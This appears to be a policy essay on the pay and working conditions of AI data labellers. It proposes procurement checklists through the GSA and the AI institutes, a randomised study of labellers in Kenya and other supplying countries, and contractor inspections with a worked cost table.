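In March 2026 the American centre agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA) to help federal agencies evaluate AI before they use it. The GSA buys goods and services for the rest of the government and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI systems. In *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (NIST, 2026), the centre promises methods for evaluating "performance, security, and functionality" in the tasks officials actually do. According to the GSA, the two bodies will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

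Those tests could not show what labellers earned, so a labour criterion would also require checking documents. GSA could add a checklist question on whether the developer had completed the disclosure form. Its staff would compare the reported wages with the legal minimums where the work took place and ask the developer to explain any shortfall. The agency could then sign a contract requiring the developer to correct the problem in future work, and refuse to renew it if nothing changed.

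A shared checklist could reach many agencies. More than 25 were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026). A developer would have to answer the question only once, and could not avoid it by selling to a less careful agency on the platform.

Advice alone would not force an agency to reject a developer, though. GSA would need to change its contract terms, or the government would need to change its purchasing rules, before a developer could lose a sale over low pay. Federal rules already forbid contractors and subcontractors from using forced labour or taking workers' identity documents while carrying out a contract, but they do not cover low pay. Since most of the labelling for a chatbot is finished before an agency buys it, the criterion would have to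 cover work on earlier versions or apply to the next one.

The current American government is unlikely to add such a check, because GSA wants agencies to adopt AI faster and the check might slow them down. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current tasks, none of which concerns labour. A British minister could copy the arrangement more easily, because the Cabinet Office is now responsible for both purchasing policy and the AI Security Institute.

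In either country, the purchasing body should be responsible for the criterion. The institute would supply a short guide to the stages at which developers use data workers and answer questions about unclear forms.

### A joint project with Kenya and other supplying countries

The Network could test directly whether working conditions affect safety data. Researchers could improve conditions for half of the labellers and compare the two groups, since it would be unethical to give some labellers worse conditions for an experiment.

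1. Members that wanted to take part would invite Kenya, Ghana, the Philippines and Colombia, even though only Kenya belongs to the Network.
2. Labellers' associations, employers and researchers in those countries would choose the improvements, such as longer breaks, lower targets and clearer instructions.
3. An ethics board would approve the plan, and contractors would agree in writing not to punish anyone for their answers.
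4. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to current or improved conditions and give both groups the same passages to label.
5. Developers would train two small filters on the two sets of labels, and the institutes would test which one let more dangerous material through.
6. The group would publish the results, with measures of sleep and distress as well as accuracy.

The experiment does not have to be large. Suppose each person labels 500 passages, the improvements raise accuracy from 84% to 87%, and the correlation between results from the same person is 0.05. With about 112 labellers in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of distress might need more people, and a study of lasting trauma would take years.

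The institutes could contribute the fifth step, which earlier research lacks. The International Labour Organization would be a better host for the other steps, because governments, unions and employers already negotiate there. The African safety institute that Segun and colleagues propose could become another partner if governments create it. Inviting several countries that supply workers at the same time might ease fears in Kenya of losing outsourced jobs.

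The main weakness of a voluntary study is that contractors can refuse to take part. Those that volunteer are likely to treat their staff better than average, and a client could quietly tell others to stay out. The results could still show whether better conditions improve labels, but they would not reliably show how common bad conditions are.

### Inspection

Inspectors would start with a list of contractors from the disclosure forms. They would choose some for their risks, such as work with violent material, and others at random, so that no firm could assume it would not be inspected. They would arrive without notice, copy contracts, payslips and task logs, and check whether the hours in the logs matched the hours paid. They would also interview workers away from the workplace. They would then give the contractor and its client a deadline for repaying wages or changing targets, and return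 to check that they had done so.

British officials cannot inspect a labelling firm in Kenya on their own authority. They would need either the Kenyan government's consent or a right of access in a developer's contract with the firm. Even then, they could not order the firm to pay workers what it owed them.

Workers may be afraid to talk to inspectors. In BehanBox's *Data Work Under Big Tech Is a Form of Modern Slavery* (2026), a former Sama worker says managers targeted them and began finding mistakes, so their quality score fell from 100% to 56%. The article also reports that some employers use surveillance to detect the word "union" or conversations in bathrooms. One person's account cannot establish how common such treatment is, but it is a good reason to interview workers away from the office and to check later whether anyone who spoke lost their job.

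Companies have used private social audits for decades to check conditions at suppliers, and some of these audits have failed terribly. The Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi received a respected labour certificate in August 2012. A fire there the next month killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped inside.

Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 supplier audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations if they had visited the factory before, if their team was all male or had less experience or training, or if the supplier paid for the audit. The study could not measure how many violations the auditors missed, because it had no independent record of conditions in each factory.

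*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment on pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. In one group, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that had broken the limit. Underpayment of workers is harder to measure than air pollution, but auditors who depend on the firms they check have the same incentive to overlook violations.

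The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse for tests of AI models, which would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and decide who audits whom. Governments could use the same system for data-labelling contractors, but the worst firms would never opt in. Fairwork (2025) published a follow-up assessment of Sama's sites in Kenya and Uganda, but the first assessment, in 2023, took place because Sama had invited Fairwork.

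### What would 40 inspections cost?

The next table compares a team travelling from Britain with inspectors based in the countries where the contractors work. All the prices are assumptions. The visiting inspectors and accountant cost £400 a day and the local ones £150, including overheads. Each inspector spends 15 days on a contractor, including preparation and writing the report.

| Cost | Team from Britain | Local inspectors |
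|---|---|---|
| Two inspectors, 15 days each | £12,000 | £4,500 |
| Accountant, 5 days | £2,000 | £750 |
| Interviews away from the office | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Psychologist, 4 days | £2,000 | £1,000 |
| Travel | £6,000 | £750 |
| **One contractor** | **£25,000** | **£10,000** |
| 40 contractors | £1,000,000 | £400,000 |
| Ten return visits at half the cost | £125,000 | £50,000 |
| Five office staff | £450,000 | £150,000 |
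| **Total per year** | **£1,575,000** | **£600,000** |

The British institute could afford either version, since the more expensive one would cost 2.4% of its £66 million a year. The more expensive version would take about a fifth of the American centre's $10 million, at $1.30 to the pound. Staffing may be a bigger problem than money, because the British institute has little more than a hundred technical staff and would need about seven full-time inspectors, a profession new to it.

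A private audit would be much cheaper. Three days of an auditor's time at £500 a day would cost £1,500 per contractor, or £60,000 for all 40. But in three days an auditor would have little time to win workers' trust or compare payslips with task logs, so the results would probably be less reliable.

Suppose 16 of the 40 contractors each employ 300 people and underpay them by $30 a month. If inspectors catch half of those contractors, 2,400 workers gain a total of about £665,000 a year. The higher wages would have to last almost two and a half years to match the cost of the British team, but only about 11 months to match the cost of local inspectors. If inspectors caught only a quarter of the contractors, both periods would double. The calculation leaves out better counselling and any improvements contractors make because they fear a visit, which might be worth more than the recovered wages.

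### Lending staff to someone else

Local inspectors cost less and have more legal power, but they may not know how AI developers organise data work. The institute could lend them two engineers for 20 days each a year, which would cost £20,000 at £500 a day for each engineer. The engineers could interpret task logs, judge whether a daily target was realistic, and trace a dataset back to the developer that ordered it. Britain's aid budget could pay for the inspections, so the institute would not have to give up any testing.

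Under this arrangement, Kenya's government might discourage its inspectors from upsetting a large foreign client, as critics say it has done in the dispute with Meta. Publishing the results and letting workers' associations report problems to the donors as well as the inspectors would make such pressure harder to hide.

Britain's anti-slavery commissioner could also read the disclosure forms, with help from the institute, and tell Parliament which developers had given evasive answers. Under the Modern Slavery Act, the commissioner encourages good practice in preventing and detecting slavery, and can ask certain public bodies to cooperate. However, the commissioner cannot take up individual cases, and most low-paid labelling is not slavery.
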